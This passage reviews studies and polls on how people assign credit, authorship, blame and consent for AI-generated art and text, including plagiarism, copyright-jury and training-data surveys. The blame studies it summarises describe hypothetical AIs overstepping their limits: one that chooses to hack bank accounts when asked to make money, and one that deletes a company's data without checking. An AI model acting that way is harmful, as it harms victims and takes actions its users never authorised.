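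Even if readers didn't penalize AI work, we would learn little about their views on consent. In an experiment by the economist Abel with 654 people, readers rated a short story lower when it had an AI label. But those who saw the label spent as long reading the story, and were willing to pay or work as much to finish it, as those who thought a human had written it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. They may only be tolerating AI writing, and could still think the AI company should have asked the novelists whose books it used.

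## Who gets credit and ownership when AI helps

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait, for $432,500, over 40 times its estimate. Christie's had advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture. Obvious had apparently reused code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had put online, and the model had been trained on Renaissance paintings. Neither Barrat nor the researchers who had invented the underlying method received any of the money.

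An AI label makes people think less of a work, but that leaves open how they would divide the credit among everyone involved.

### Describing an AI as a tool or an artist

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based two experiments on the case. In the first, 127 people read a story in which thousands of people upload images to a website, knowing that artists will use them. Timmy writes a program called ELIZA. Alice, an artist, works with ELIZA, which blends the uploaded images into a ghost and adds it to a news photograph. Casey, a curator, picks one of the resulting pictures and takes it to auction. Some participants read that the picture sold for $400,000, and others that it broke copyright law and a court imposed a $400,000 fine. Participants rated how responsible each contributor was, including ELIZA, from 1 to 7, and divided the $400,000 among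 the humans.

To measure anthropomorphism, the researchers asked how smart ELIZA was, and how far it felt what was happening around it, anticipated the artwork and planned it. They combined the four answers, each from 1 to 7, into one score:

score = 0.633 × smart + 0.372 × feel + 0.480 × anticipate + 0.479 × plan

The weights come from a statistical method that finds the combination of answers that best captures how people differ. Scores run from about 2 to 14. Someone who answers 3 to every question gets 5.9, and someone who answers 6 for "smart" and 1 for the rest gets 5.1. These scores are close, even though you can call a chess program smart without thinking it has a mind, so the score is a rough measure.

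People who scored above the median gave ELIZA 4.75 points of responsibility, compared with 3.03 from everyone else. They also gave more to Timmy and to the people who uploaded images, but about the same to Alice, so her share of the total was smaller.

The second experiment, with 320 people, tested whether the description itself causes such differences. In one version, Alice plans the picture and uses a program called ImageBrush, which carries out simple commands. In the other, a neural network called SARA "creatively plans and envisions new artworks", with minor help from Alice. Participants who read about SARA assigned more responsibility to the software and to Timmy, and less to Alice. They also gave Timmy more of the award or fine.

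Epstein and colleagues warn artists and journalists to be aware of the power of their words. But the two stories differ in more than wording. Alice does less of the work in the SARA version, so she would be expected to get less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of human-like language from the effect of what the software did.

More surprisingly, presenting the software as Timmy, with a mind of its own, increased the programmer's responsibility, whether the picture led to an award or a fine. People often worry that presenting software this way will instead let companies escape blame.

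### Robin's blog post

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked people in four countries how much credit or blame a person deserves for using AI. Between July and September 2023, they surveyed 1,802 participants, who read about Robin, a person who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin writes the post by hand using information from the internet, or generates it with either a standard language model such as ChatGPT or a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

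Compared with writing the post by hand, using AI changed Robin's average ratings by these amounts (an asterisk marks a statistically significant change):

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

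Singapore has no such figures, because a programming error showed the no-AI group information about language models, and the researchers excluded that group.

In the United States, Robin got about 25 points less credit for using a standard model than for using no AI, a large effect (d = 0.96). With a personalised model, the drop was about 7 points and not statistically significant. Earp and colleagues say that Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as for writing by hand. However, each group had fewer than 80 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 15. Credit with the personalised model also fell slightly in the other two countries. Averaging the three results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a drop of about 6 points, give or take 4. So using a personalised model probably reduces a writer's credit a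 little.

The gap between the two kinds of model is better established. Robin got 17.6 points more for using the personalised model in both the United States and Singapore, and 14.3 more in Britain. In China the gap was only 5.1 points and not statistically significant.

Earp and colleagues think the reason is that a personalised model draws on Robin's past effort. Some participants gave similar reasons. An American wrote that the standard model "did all of the work", while a Singaporean credited Robin because the personalised model's output was "not statistically derived from the masses". The researchers selected these comments and didn't formally analyse the rest. They also excluded nearly a fifth of the Americans who started the survey because they failed a comprehension check, so people who don't understand the difference between the models may judge Robin differently.

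### Why blame doesn't fall with credit

Some of the same researchers had argued in 2023 that using generative AI lowers a person's credit for good results but not their blame for bad ones, a pattern known as the credit–blame asymmetry. Credit usually requires effort, skill or creativity, and people who use AI need less of these. Blame requires only carelessness, and Robin skims the post just as quickly in every version. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that as people rely more on AI, they risk more blame while earning less praise.

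In every country and condition, participants rated Robin's blame for the harmful post higher than Robin's credit for the useful one. This is weaker evidence for the asymmetry than it seems, because credit and blame have separate scales. A score of 80 for blame need not mean more than a score of 60 for credit, just as 80 degrees Fahrenheit isn't hotter than 60 degrees Celsius. The gap also appeared when Robin used no AI, so AI can't be its only cause.

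It is better to look at each scale on its own. The American results then fit the asymmetry well, since a standard model greatly lowered credit and did not significantly change blame. In Britain, when Robin used AI, he lost credit for a good post and also got 11 to 13 points more blame for a bad one. Perhaps British participants thought it more careless to skim a chatbot's text than to skim your own.

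Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology. Earp and colleagues suggest that, if the difference is real, it may arise because people suspect that errors in a personalised model's output come from the user's own earlier writing.

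The asymmetry also has limits when the AI chooses how to do a task. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, whose request was innocent. But this blame may shift to people when the AI can't be legally at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors who could no longer assign blame to the AI often moved it to the user or the victim.

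### Authors and owners of AI pictures

Someone can deserve credit for a picture without being its author or owning any rights in it. Lima and colleagues asked about authorship and rights in their AI art competition, where the images came from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and each prize was $25. Participants rated how far they agreed that each contributor was an author, from −3 to 3, with 0 as neutral. They then chose who should have the rights to display and copy the image, and could pick as many contributors as they liked.

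| Contributor | Average agreement that it is an author | Chose it for commercial rights | Chose it for non-commercial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 | About 50% | About 50% |
| User | 0.51 | Over 60% | Over 60% |
| AI model | 0.03 | About 19% | About 27% |
| Company that developed the model | −0.48 | About 33% | About 41% |

Participants favoured the users and the training artists over the company, even though the company built the model. Support for both as authors was mild, about a sixth of the way from neutral to strong agreement. The users and artists were also the only humans on the list, and Lima and colleagues point out that people might have given more authorship to the company's programmers than to the company itself.

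When scoring images for the prizes, creators rated their own 1.7 to 2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than other participants rated the same images. They also credited themselves with more effort and creativity than people who had only judged images gave them. But they didn't claim more authorship. Participants who made an image and also judged other people's agreed more strongly, by 0.65 points, that the other users were authors. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to avoid an author's liability, for instance if an image infringed someone's copyright. Seeing what others did with the same software may also have made them appreciate the human contribution more.

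Self-interest may still have somewhat influenced how people assigned rights. Creators' odds of granting commercial copying rights to the artists whose work trained the model were about half those of uninvolved judges, although this result was borderline.

The user's share of the credit also depends on whether we compare AI help with working alone or with help from another person. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equal contribution. Lima and colleagues cite another study in which creators got more credit when they worked with generative AI than when they worked with another person. Robin may therefore lose credit by using a chatbot instead of writing alone, but would perhaps lose more by hiring a ghostwriter.

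### Reworking what an AI made

A user who edits an AI's output has a better claim to it, but people and copyright law may disagree about how much better. In 2022 Jason Allen won first prize in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had given the image generator Midjourney 624 prompts and then edited the picture in Photoshop, but the US Copyright Office refused to register it. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in a separate case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The Office still considers case by case whether a work contains enough human expression.

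Kamper, Lin and Holyoak's *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?* tests whether people think an AI starting point taints what an artist does with it afterwards. In the first study, 235 students read about Alex, who creates a picture either with digital drawing tools or by prompting an AI, and then makes a second version by hand. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the second version's creativity 1.12 if Alex had changed nothing, 1.82 if Alex had only adjusted things like colour and contrast, and 3.49 if the changes were dramatic.

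The source of the first picture hardly mattered. Second versions averaged 2.20 when Alex had drawn the original and 2.08 when an AI had generated it. In a second study, 119 students also learned how long Alex had spent on the original. They gave slightly lower creativity scores when it had taken 100 hours than when it had taken ten hours or less.

Kamper and colleagues conclude that the law should recognise what artists add to AI output. That may be right, but their evidence is limited. They asked students how much creativity went into the second version of Alex's picture. Alex made all the changes by hand in both groups, so the students had little reason to care how Alex made the first version. The researchers didn't ask who should own the result, and the students might have been less generous if Alex had wanted to stop others from copying it.

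Many people seem to think that much less reworking is enough. Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI models, polled 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe, Britain and Latin America. According to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 69% said that AI output belongs to them if they supplied the instructions and approved the final version. The figure rose only to 74% if they revised it. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) cites research in which people felt that AI-generated text was more their own when they had more influence over it, but what they declared about its authorship didn't always match that feeling.

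In the same poll, 46% said they wouldn't reveal AI's role in work under their own name, and 54% said other people should. These totals don't show how many people apply a stricter standard to others than to themselves. They add up to 100%, so possibly nobody gave both answers. The Next Web still treats them as a contradiction, and TechRadar ran a similar headline, *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*. Use.AI also benefits if AI use seems normal, and it didn't disclose how it chose its respondents.

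Still, writers have a reason to hide their use of ChatGPT if readers would give them 25 points less credit for it.

### Whose past work counts

The studies by Earp and Lima suggest that people give credit to those whose past effort the output draws on. A model fine-tuned on Robin's writing draws on Robin's effort, so Robin keeps most of the credit. A standard model draws on other people's effort, and Lima's participants treated the artists among them as authors. If people apply this idea consistently, they would say that Ruth, whose novel a company used to train its chatbot, deserves some credit for the chatbot's stories.

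But Robin may be getting too much credit. One of Earp's participants thought the personalised model's post "was mainly composed of the author's own data", although the model had first learned to write from far more text by other people. If credit follows past effort, those people should get much of it even when the model is personalised. A defender of Robin could reply that the other people's text supplied the grammar and general knowledge, and that we usually credit a writer for ideas and style, which came from Robin.

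The people who supplied the images also received much less credit in Epstein's experiments than the training artists did in Lima's. Epstein's participants gave the most responsibility and money to the artist, then the curator, then the programmer, and the least to the people who uploaded images. The uploaders had shared ordinary images knowing that artists would use them, so they had a weaker claim than artists whom nobody asked. Epstein's participants also had to divide a fixed sum of money, whereas Lima's could name training artists as authors without giving anything up.

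Some artists reject the idea altogether. For *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed two digital artists, each with 22 years of experience. Both thought the author is whoever came up with the concept. One said artists have always borrowed from others, so using their work as training data poses no special problem for ownership. The artist also noted that we credit Michelangelo, not his apprentices, with the Sistine Chapel. Two interviews can't show how common this view is, but it is consistent with the artist's high ranking in Epstein's experiments.

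The reasoning behind the credit–blame asymmetry implies that Ruth can deserve credit when the chatbot writes a good story without sharing the blame when it writes disinformation. Credit can come from effort, which Ruth put into her novel, but blame requires something like carelessness, and she did nothing careless. She may not even have known about the training. Robin is in the reverse position, getting little credit for using a standard model but all the usual blame.

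To test the idea properly, Earp's experiment would need another version in which Robin uses a model fine-tuned on Ruth's writing and participants rate how much credit each of them deserves. If they give Ruth a lot, they care about whose effort the post draws on. If they give her hardly any, they may only care how much Robin contributed, and we would learn little from the result for the personalised model about what people think artists deserve when models are trained on their work.

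Crediting each artist is also technically difficult. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a study in which Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a way to regenerate an image as though a given part of the training data had never existed. When the training set was large enough, removing any one piece made no significant difference to the image. In an earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), they had found that single examples have less influence as the training set grows. Dai calls it "sort of ironic" that, if training is infringement, a company that infringes on more work produces outputs that infringe less.

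This finding, like the scale of training, weakens each artist's claim but not the claim of artists as a group. As Dai points out, the model wouldn't exist if developers removed every artwork from the training data. Better measurements wouldn't settle who should be paid. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for estimating each training example's influence, warns that such scores alone don't establish a right to compensation.

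An artist's individual claim is much stronger when someone fine-tunes a model on her work alone. If a stranger does this with an illustrator's drawings and sells the pictures it produces, those pictures depend heavily on her past effort and hardly at all on the stranger's. By the reasoning that let Robin keep the credit for a personalised model, the illustrator should get most of the credit, although she might have preferred to be able to refuse the use of her work.

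## How people judge plagiarism, infringement and harm involving AI

If a stranger published an illustrator's drawings under his own name, most people would side with the illustrator. They may react differently if he took the drawings from an image generator, which has no career to damage. Adding an AI to a story about wrongdoing makes people's judgments harsher in some experiments and more lenient in others, and this pattern helps explain what they object to.

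### Copying a poem from ChatGPT

*Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments with 1,705 US residents. In each one, a character named Emma enters a poetry competition with a poem that a friend wrote for her, that ChatGPT generated, or that she took from a little-known poetry blog, and she doesn't credit the source. Participants rated how immoral this was, usually on a scale from 1 to 7.

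In the first experiment, with 315 people, copying from the blog scored 6.18, copying from ChatGPT 5.67 and copying from the friend 5.65. All three ratings are high, and the gap between the blog and ChatGPT is fairly small (d of about 0.4). Copying from the blog was also rated worst when 282 people judged Emma for copying 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of her poem. Their judgments were harsher when she had copied more, whatever the source. The blog was again rated worst when 111 people rated all three sources alongside other misdeeds, such as hacking the competition's website.

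The blogger, unlike the friend, hadn't agreed to anything, so the researchers then varied permission. In the fourth and fifth experiments, with 589 and 408 people, the source either told Emma to use the poem any way she liked or asked her not to share it with anyone. The average ratings were:

| Source of the poem | Fourth experiment, permission | Fourth experiment, refusal | Fifth experiment, permission | Fifth experiment, refusal |
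|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 4.04 | 5.88 | 3.96 | 6.09 |
| Blog | 4.39 | 6.02 | 5.11 | 6.21 |
| ChatGPT | 4.53 | 4.91 | 5.33 | 5.61 |

When a human refused, people judged Emma 1.1 to 2.1 points more harshly than when that person agreed. When ChatGPT refused, the difference was 0.4 points in one experiment and 0.3 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. The average is about a third of a point, give or take 0.4, so people may give ChatGPT's refusal a little weight or none.

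In Brake and colleagues' fourth experiment, the sources no longer differed once they all gave permission. Their summary presents this as a general result, but in the fifth experiment people were much more forgiving about the friend's poem than about the other two. The researchers aren't sure why.

### Harm to the creator and unearned rewards

There are two main accounts of why people condemn plagiarism. The harm account is that plagiarism takes credit and control away from the person who made the work. The false-benefit account is that the plagiarist gets praise or money she didn't earn.

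The harm account explains why a friend's refusal matters but ChatGPT's doesn't, since ChatGPT has nothing to lose. It doesn't explain why people still gave Emma about 4 out of 7 when her friend had happily agreed. The false-benefit account does, because in every version Emma takes credit for a poem she didn't write.

People might also condemn Emma for deceiving readers or for beating honest competitors. The fifth experiment largely removed both reasons by having Emma send her poem to a private foundation that gave a small cash prize to every good entry and didn't announce the results. People condemned her about as strongly as before. She still deceived the foundation, but deception alone doesn't seem to bother people as much, since participants in the third experiment didn't much mind when Emma lied about how long a poem had taken her.

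Brake and colleagues also mention a variant of the harm account, on which Emma violates the blogger's rights even if he loses nothing. Similarly, a trespasser violates your rights by walking across your field, even without damaging it. This variant better fits Ruth's complaint about training, since she may not have lost any sales because of the company.

The experiments reveal less about whether people think ChatGPT's poems belong to the poets whose work it was trained on. Anyone who thinks so should give little weight to ChatGPT's permission, because the poem isn't ChatGPT's to give away. The harsh ratings in the fifth experiment fit this idea. But in the first three experiments, people judged copying from ChatGPT about as leniently as copying from a willing friend, which suggests that few of them had the poets in mind. Brake and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have rated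 Emma more harshly simply for using a model trained without creators' consent.

### Credit that goes to the wrong person

*The Property in Intellectual Property* (Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier, 2026) argues that reputation explains many of these judgments. Copying a song doesn't take it away from anyone, but falsely claiming to have written it takes credit from the person who did. If Patrick plays Luke's guitar piece and claims it as his own, listeners admire Patrick too much and Luke too little. The listeners also lose out, because they now have a false idea of who is talented.

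In their first study, 657 people read about two plagiarists and chose the one who had behaved worse. Between 60% and 63% picked the plagiarist who got more undeserved gratitude, who deprived the creator of more gratitude, or who passed off the more impressive piece. When one plagiarist had fooled six friends and the other only one, 72% picked the one who had fooled six. Since participants had to pick one of the two, these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

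In the second study, 1,355 people each read one story and rated how acceptable the behaviour was. Nearly everyone (95%) condemned a man who published a colleague's story as his own, and 93% condemned a man who did the same with a dead writer's forgotten novel. When a man submitted an AI's story to a magazine under his own name and won praise for his creativity, 86% condemned him, and 85% condemned a businessman who hired a ghostwriter and took the credit. Only 4% objected to fan fiction that credited the original author.

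These judgments don't follow the law, since ghostwriting is legal and Darcy and colleagues class the fan fiction as illegal. The figures for the AI and the ghostwriter are similar, as were those for ChatGPT and a willing friend in Emma's case, which were about equal. Many people seem to treat a chatbot like a ghostwriter who is willing to stay anonymous.

However, no version of the story had Michael tell the magazine about the AI, so some of the 86% may object to AI-written stories even when the author is open about using AI. Reputation also can't fully explain objections to training. A company that trains a chatbot on Ruth's novel doesn't claim to have written it, and nobody thinks less of her as a writer. If people cared only about reputation, they would see training as similar to fan fiction, and a list of sources would satisfy them. But the public overwhelmingly opposed training without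 consent in Loakman and Lin's survey. Money may be one reason people judge the two differently, since the fan fiction writer in the story earned none.

### Copyright claims against a designer and an AI

Judges made the main US rulings on AI training, but a jury may have to decide whether one picture infringes the copyright in another. In *AI Artists on the Stand*, Avery and Schuster tested whether people apply the same standard to pictures made by humans and by AI.

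In July 2023, 397 US residents read about Jessica Cassatt, a painter who isn't famous yet. A large company wants an advertisement in her style and gets one from either a freelance designer or an AI art generator. Cassatt sees the advertisement and sues. All participants saw her painting and the advertisement, and whether they read about a designer or an AI made no difference to which pictures they saw. The researchers explained that infringement requires the two works to be "substantially similar" and that copyright doesn't protect a style. In October, another 204 people read almost the same story about a small business. Participants in both studies rated how far they agreed with three statements, from 0 to 6:

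| Statement | Designer, July | AI, July | Designer, October | AI, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 | 2.29 | 2.92 |
| If I owned the copyright, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 | 2.09 | 2.92 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 | 1.95 | 2.77 |

People judged the AI more harshly on every statement, with an effect size (d) of about 0.4 each time. But the average ratings for the AI were close to 3, the midpoint of the scale. The AI moved people only from leaning against Cassatt to being roughly undecided.

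In July, participants also chose harsher remedies for the AI. Average damages were $7,719 for the AI and $5,931 for the designer, though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Dislike of big companies is unlikely to explain the results, since the gaps were just as large for the small business.

Avery and Schuster suspect that people use a finding of similarity to punish behaviour they think is unfair. They cite an experiment by Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, in which people were more likely to call a copy substantially similar to the original if the original had taken two months to make instead of ten minutes. The time makes no difference to how the pictures look, but copying two months' work seems meaner. Cassatt's case fits this explanation. People thought the AI's picture had taken less effort than the designer's, that creating it was less ethical (2.12 against 2.88)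 and using it less fair (2.05 against 2.91). If the explanation is right, the participants were doing what Bowers and Robinson expect of jurors who find a rule unjust.

A misunderstanding of how AI works could also be part of the reason. Participants read that the designer or the AI had a "broad art knowledge base, which included Jessica's paintings." For a designer, this means she has seen the paintings and remembers them, but for an AI it sounds like the database many people imagine inside a chatbot. Balganesh and colleagues found that people see more similarity between two pictures when they know that one artist copied the other. So participants who imagined the AI working from a stored copy may have found more similarities because they were looking for them. Avery and Schuster didn't ask participants how they thought the AI worked.

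This is the closest anyone has come to comparing Clara with the computer program, and people judged the machine more harshly. But they were judging one commercial picture in a living artist's style, and they might see the training itself differently. Real jurors also hear evidence and discuss it, which could narrow or widen the gap. If the gap persisted among real jurors, companies would face more legal risk if they used AI, even when the law treats the two pictures alike.

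### Blame for the user, the AI and the developer

People are often more lenient towards the machine with other kinds of harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* tested several versions of a story about an AI that hacks into bank accounts, varying who gave the instructions and who thought of hacking. Participants in Britain and the United States rated the blame from 0 to 100. About 50 to 90 people read each version.

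| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human tells the AI to hack, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| A human asks the AI for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to get money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a human to hack, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks a human for money, and the human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

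When only the human or only the AI had chosen a crime, the one that chose it got more of the blame. But people held humans to a higher standard for the same act. A human who chose to hack got 94 points, while an AI that did so got 74. Following orders excused the AI (47) much more than the human (87), presumably because people think a human could have refused.

Even in the third story, where the AI acts on its own initiative, the user gets 49 points despite doing nothing obviously wrong. Perhaps people think that anyone who uses a powerful AI should supervise it.

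Other versions of the story include the company that developed the AI. In one, the company learns before release that the AI can attack banks and releases it anyway. In another, it never tests for this. Participants thought the company had played a large part in causing the losses, and it made little difference whether the company had known of the danger or had failed to test for it. Including the company lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

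This is some evidence against the worry that companies can shift blame onto their machines. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* likewise reports that people tend to shift blame from an AI to the humans who designed it.

### Discrimination by algorithms

People may still blame a company less when its software discriminates than when its employees do. Amazon once developed a program to rate job applicants, and it marked down résumés that contained phrases like "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it. Before ChatGPT's release, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based experiments on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Across eight studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human recruiter did. They were also less likely to hold the company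 responsible or find it legally liable.

The researchers' explanation is that people don't think an algorithm is prejudiced. People may suspect that a recruiter who turns down a qualified woman dislikes women, but they don't suspect this of a program. Outrage rose when participants read that men at a company known for sexism had written the algorithm, because participants could suspect those men of prejudice. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm reduced inequality than when their employees did, so algorithms seem to weaken both outrage and praise.

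*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports later evidence of the opposite. Across four studies, 1,252 participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. Both found that perceived prejudice affects how people react, but they differ on whether people see more of it in humans or in algorithms. News stories about biased software may have changed some minds, or the result may depend on how the researchers describe the algorithm.

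The people affected by an AI's decision may be lenient too. *For Me or Against Me* found that people who got an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, if it came from an AI. A rejected applicant who assumes the software was neutral is unlikely to complain.

If outrage depends on motive, it is a poor guide to how much harm an algorithm does. A biased hiring program has no hostile motive, but a woman it rejects still loses the job, and it may reject thousands of others. Low outrage is therefore weak evidence that the company has done nothing wrong. Bigman and colleagues worry that low outrage could also weaken collective action against discrimination.

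### Where people are harsher on machines

People tend to blame a machine more than a person for a life-and-death decision. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 195 Chinese undergraduates a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a railway worker, or an AI program, diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Students gave the AI 44 points of blame out of 100 and the worker 32 (d of about 0.5). Whether the trolley was diverted made no difference, so the students can't have been objecting to a particular choice and may instead have thought that a machine shouldn't be making it.

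In a second experiment, the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge. Students objected strongly to the pushing and didn't care much who did it. Perhaps when an act is shocking enough, people think less about who should decide.

Traffic accidents are another exception. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people usually blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Avery and Schuster compare two accidents at Amazon warehouses. In 2018, a robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to hospital, and the story made international news. A human had caused the same accident in Indiana a few months earlier, and hardly anyone noticed. This may only mean that accidents caused by robots are more newsworthy.

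Companies may have fared worse with AI in Cassatt's lawsuit but better in the hiring studies because AI changes what people suspect. A program has no grudge against women, so malice seems less likely when one is involved, and people are more lenient about wrongs they normally put down to malice. But a company that uses AI instead of a designer seems to be taking a shortcut, and a company that lets AI decide who lives seems to be handing over a decision it should have made itself. In those cases, people would be objecting to the human choice to use AI. No experiment has compared the two kinds of case directly.

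### Blaming something that can't suffer

People blame AI even though most of them don't think it can feel anything. Psychologists distinguish between agency, the capacity to plan and control oneself, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain. ChatGPT's apparent lack of experience would explain why people don't think Emma wrongs it. Blame could depend more on agency, in which case people could, without contradiction, blame an AI for doing wrong while thinking that nobody can wrong it.

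*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault in stories about accidents involving AI, and 36% gave the AI some of it. When they rated the AI systems they use in daily life, 66% put both pain and pleasure at zero. Jurors who saw more experience in AI blamed it only slightly more (a correlation of 0.11), which suggests that people can blame AI without believing it can suffer. But the correlation with agency was about as weak, at 0.12, so agency doesn't explain much either. The measure of agency was also less reliable than the measure of experience, and the AI systems jurors use every day may seem quite different to them from the ones in the stories.

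Some jurors judged AI by the standard they would have applied to a person. They had learned that fault involves a lack of reasonable care, and one assigned an AI 65% of the fault because it deleted a company's data "without checking with anyone first."

The jurors weren't asked whether they wanted to punish the AI, and people can find fault with an AI without wanting that. Wanting to punish an AI doesn't require believing that it can suffer, unless the aim is to make it suffer for what it did. People might want a hacking AI shut down because it's dangerous, just as they'd want a car with bad brakes off the road. They might also want a court to say publicly that what happened was wrong, or hope that the penalty will hurt the company.

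### Victims who pay for the AI's mistakes

The law doesn't let an AI bear fault, so any share a juror gives it has to go to someone else. In the same study, the researchers told jurors this and asked them to divide the fault again. If a company that runs an AI should answer for it as it would for an employee, the company should take on the AI's whole share. For example, if a juror first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, the company's share should rise to 55%. But in 71 of the 97 cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user.

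Part of this is arithmetic, because a juror who keeps the other three shares in proportion ends up assigning about 12% to the victim, 47% to the company and 41% to the user. After allowing for this, the researchers still found extra blame going to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 cases.

One juror, judging a story about a leaked manuscript, started with these numbers and then raised the victim's share of the fault from 10% to 25%. In a state that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, someone who lost $100,000 would receive $15,000 less as a result.

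## What people say about using their work and data for training

The experiments on copying and blame mostly concern what happens after a company has trained its AI. The main evidence on how people view the training itself comes from polls, and organisations that wanted a particular answer paid for many of them.

### Polls without an interested sponsor

In *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024), the polling company YouGov asked more than 12,800 US adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". Of the respondents, 44% said companies should not be allowed to, 20% said they should, and 36% took neither side. Opposition differed little by party, at 43% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans.

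In the same survey, 28% thought AI companies rarely or never have permission from copyright holders, and 22% thought they always or usually do. The belief that companies usually get permission makes training look more innocent than it is, as does the belief that programmers write a chatbot's rules by hand. Some of the 22% might object if they knew more.

In early 2024, Pew Research Center asked Americans about credit, a smaller demand than consent. 54% thought programs like ChatGPT need to credit the sources they rely on, and the answers were consistent across seven examples. America's Newspapers reports that 14% thought the programs don't need to, and about a third weren't sure. In both surveys, about half the public sided with creators and about a third had no view.

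These surveys are from 2024, but opinion may not have changed much since, at least in Britain. YouGov surveyed 5,406 British adults for *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content* (2024), which asked about content from publishers and artists. It asked another 9,816 the same question in March 2026, and none of the five answers gained or lost more than four percentage points.

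### Polls with a sponsor

Polls that the creative industries pay for show much more support for creators. The Australian Recording Industry Association hired RedBridge Group to survey 1,524 adults in October 2026, and announced the results under the headline *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*. In Britain, a publisher paid YouGov to survey 2,221 adults, as InPublishing reported in *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*.

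People vs Big Tech, a campaign group more interested in personal data, paid for a YouGov survey of about 1,000 adults in each of six EU countries. Palstra (2026) describes the survey in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, hired Freshwater Strategy to survey British voters and published *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026).

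| Sponsor | Where | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording industry (ARIA) | Australia | Keeping the rule that AI companies need permission, "even if some AI companies chose not to train their models in Australia" | 78% would keep it, 9% would change the law |
| Publisher (InPublishing) | Britain | Making companies pay for the content they train on | 67% for, 9% against |
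| Campaign group (Palstra) | Six EU countries | Training on personal data without asking first, "even if people can opt out later" | 73–87% opposed, depending on the country |
| Technology industry (CCIA) | Britain | Letting AI models "learn from publicly available online content" | Supporters lead opponents by 14 points |

A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything by choosing how the question is worded. CCIA's question uses the benign-sounding verb "learn" and, at least as CCIA describes it, doesn't mention copyright or payment. YouGov's American question uses "train" and "copyrighted", and opponents led by 24 points. The margins in the two surveys differ by 38 points, though the questions describe much the same practice. The surveys were in different countries and almost two years apart, so the difference can't all be attributed to wording. A pollster could measure the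 effect of wording by randomly giving each half of one sample a different version, but nobody seems to have published such a test for training data.

The two British results in the table are compatible, though they look opposed. A person can want AI to learn from news articles and also want AI companies to pay the newspapers.

CCIA also reports that supporters led by 37 points among people who use AI. If these users are the 68% of voters who said they use AI assistants, we can work out the lead among everyone else, *x*:

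0.68 × 37 + 0.32 × *x* = 14, so *x* ≈ −35.

Users therefore support training by about as much as non-users oppose it. Using AI may make people more relaxed about training, or people who dislike the training may refuse to use AI. Even among users, where supporters lead by 37 points, almost a third are opposed.

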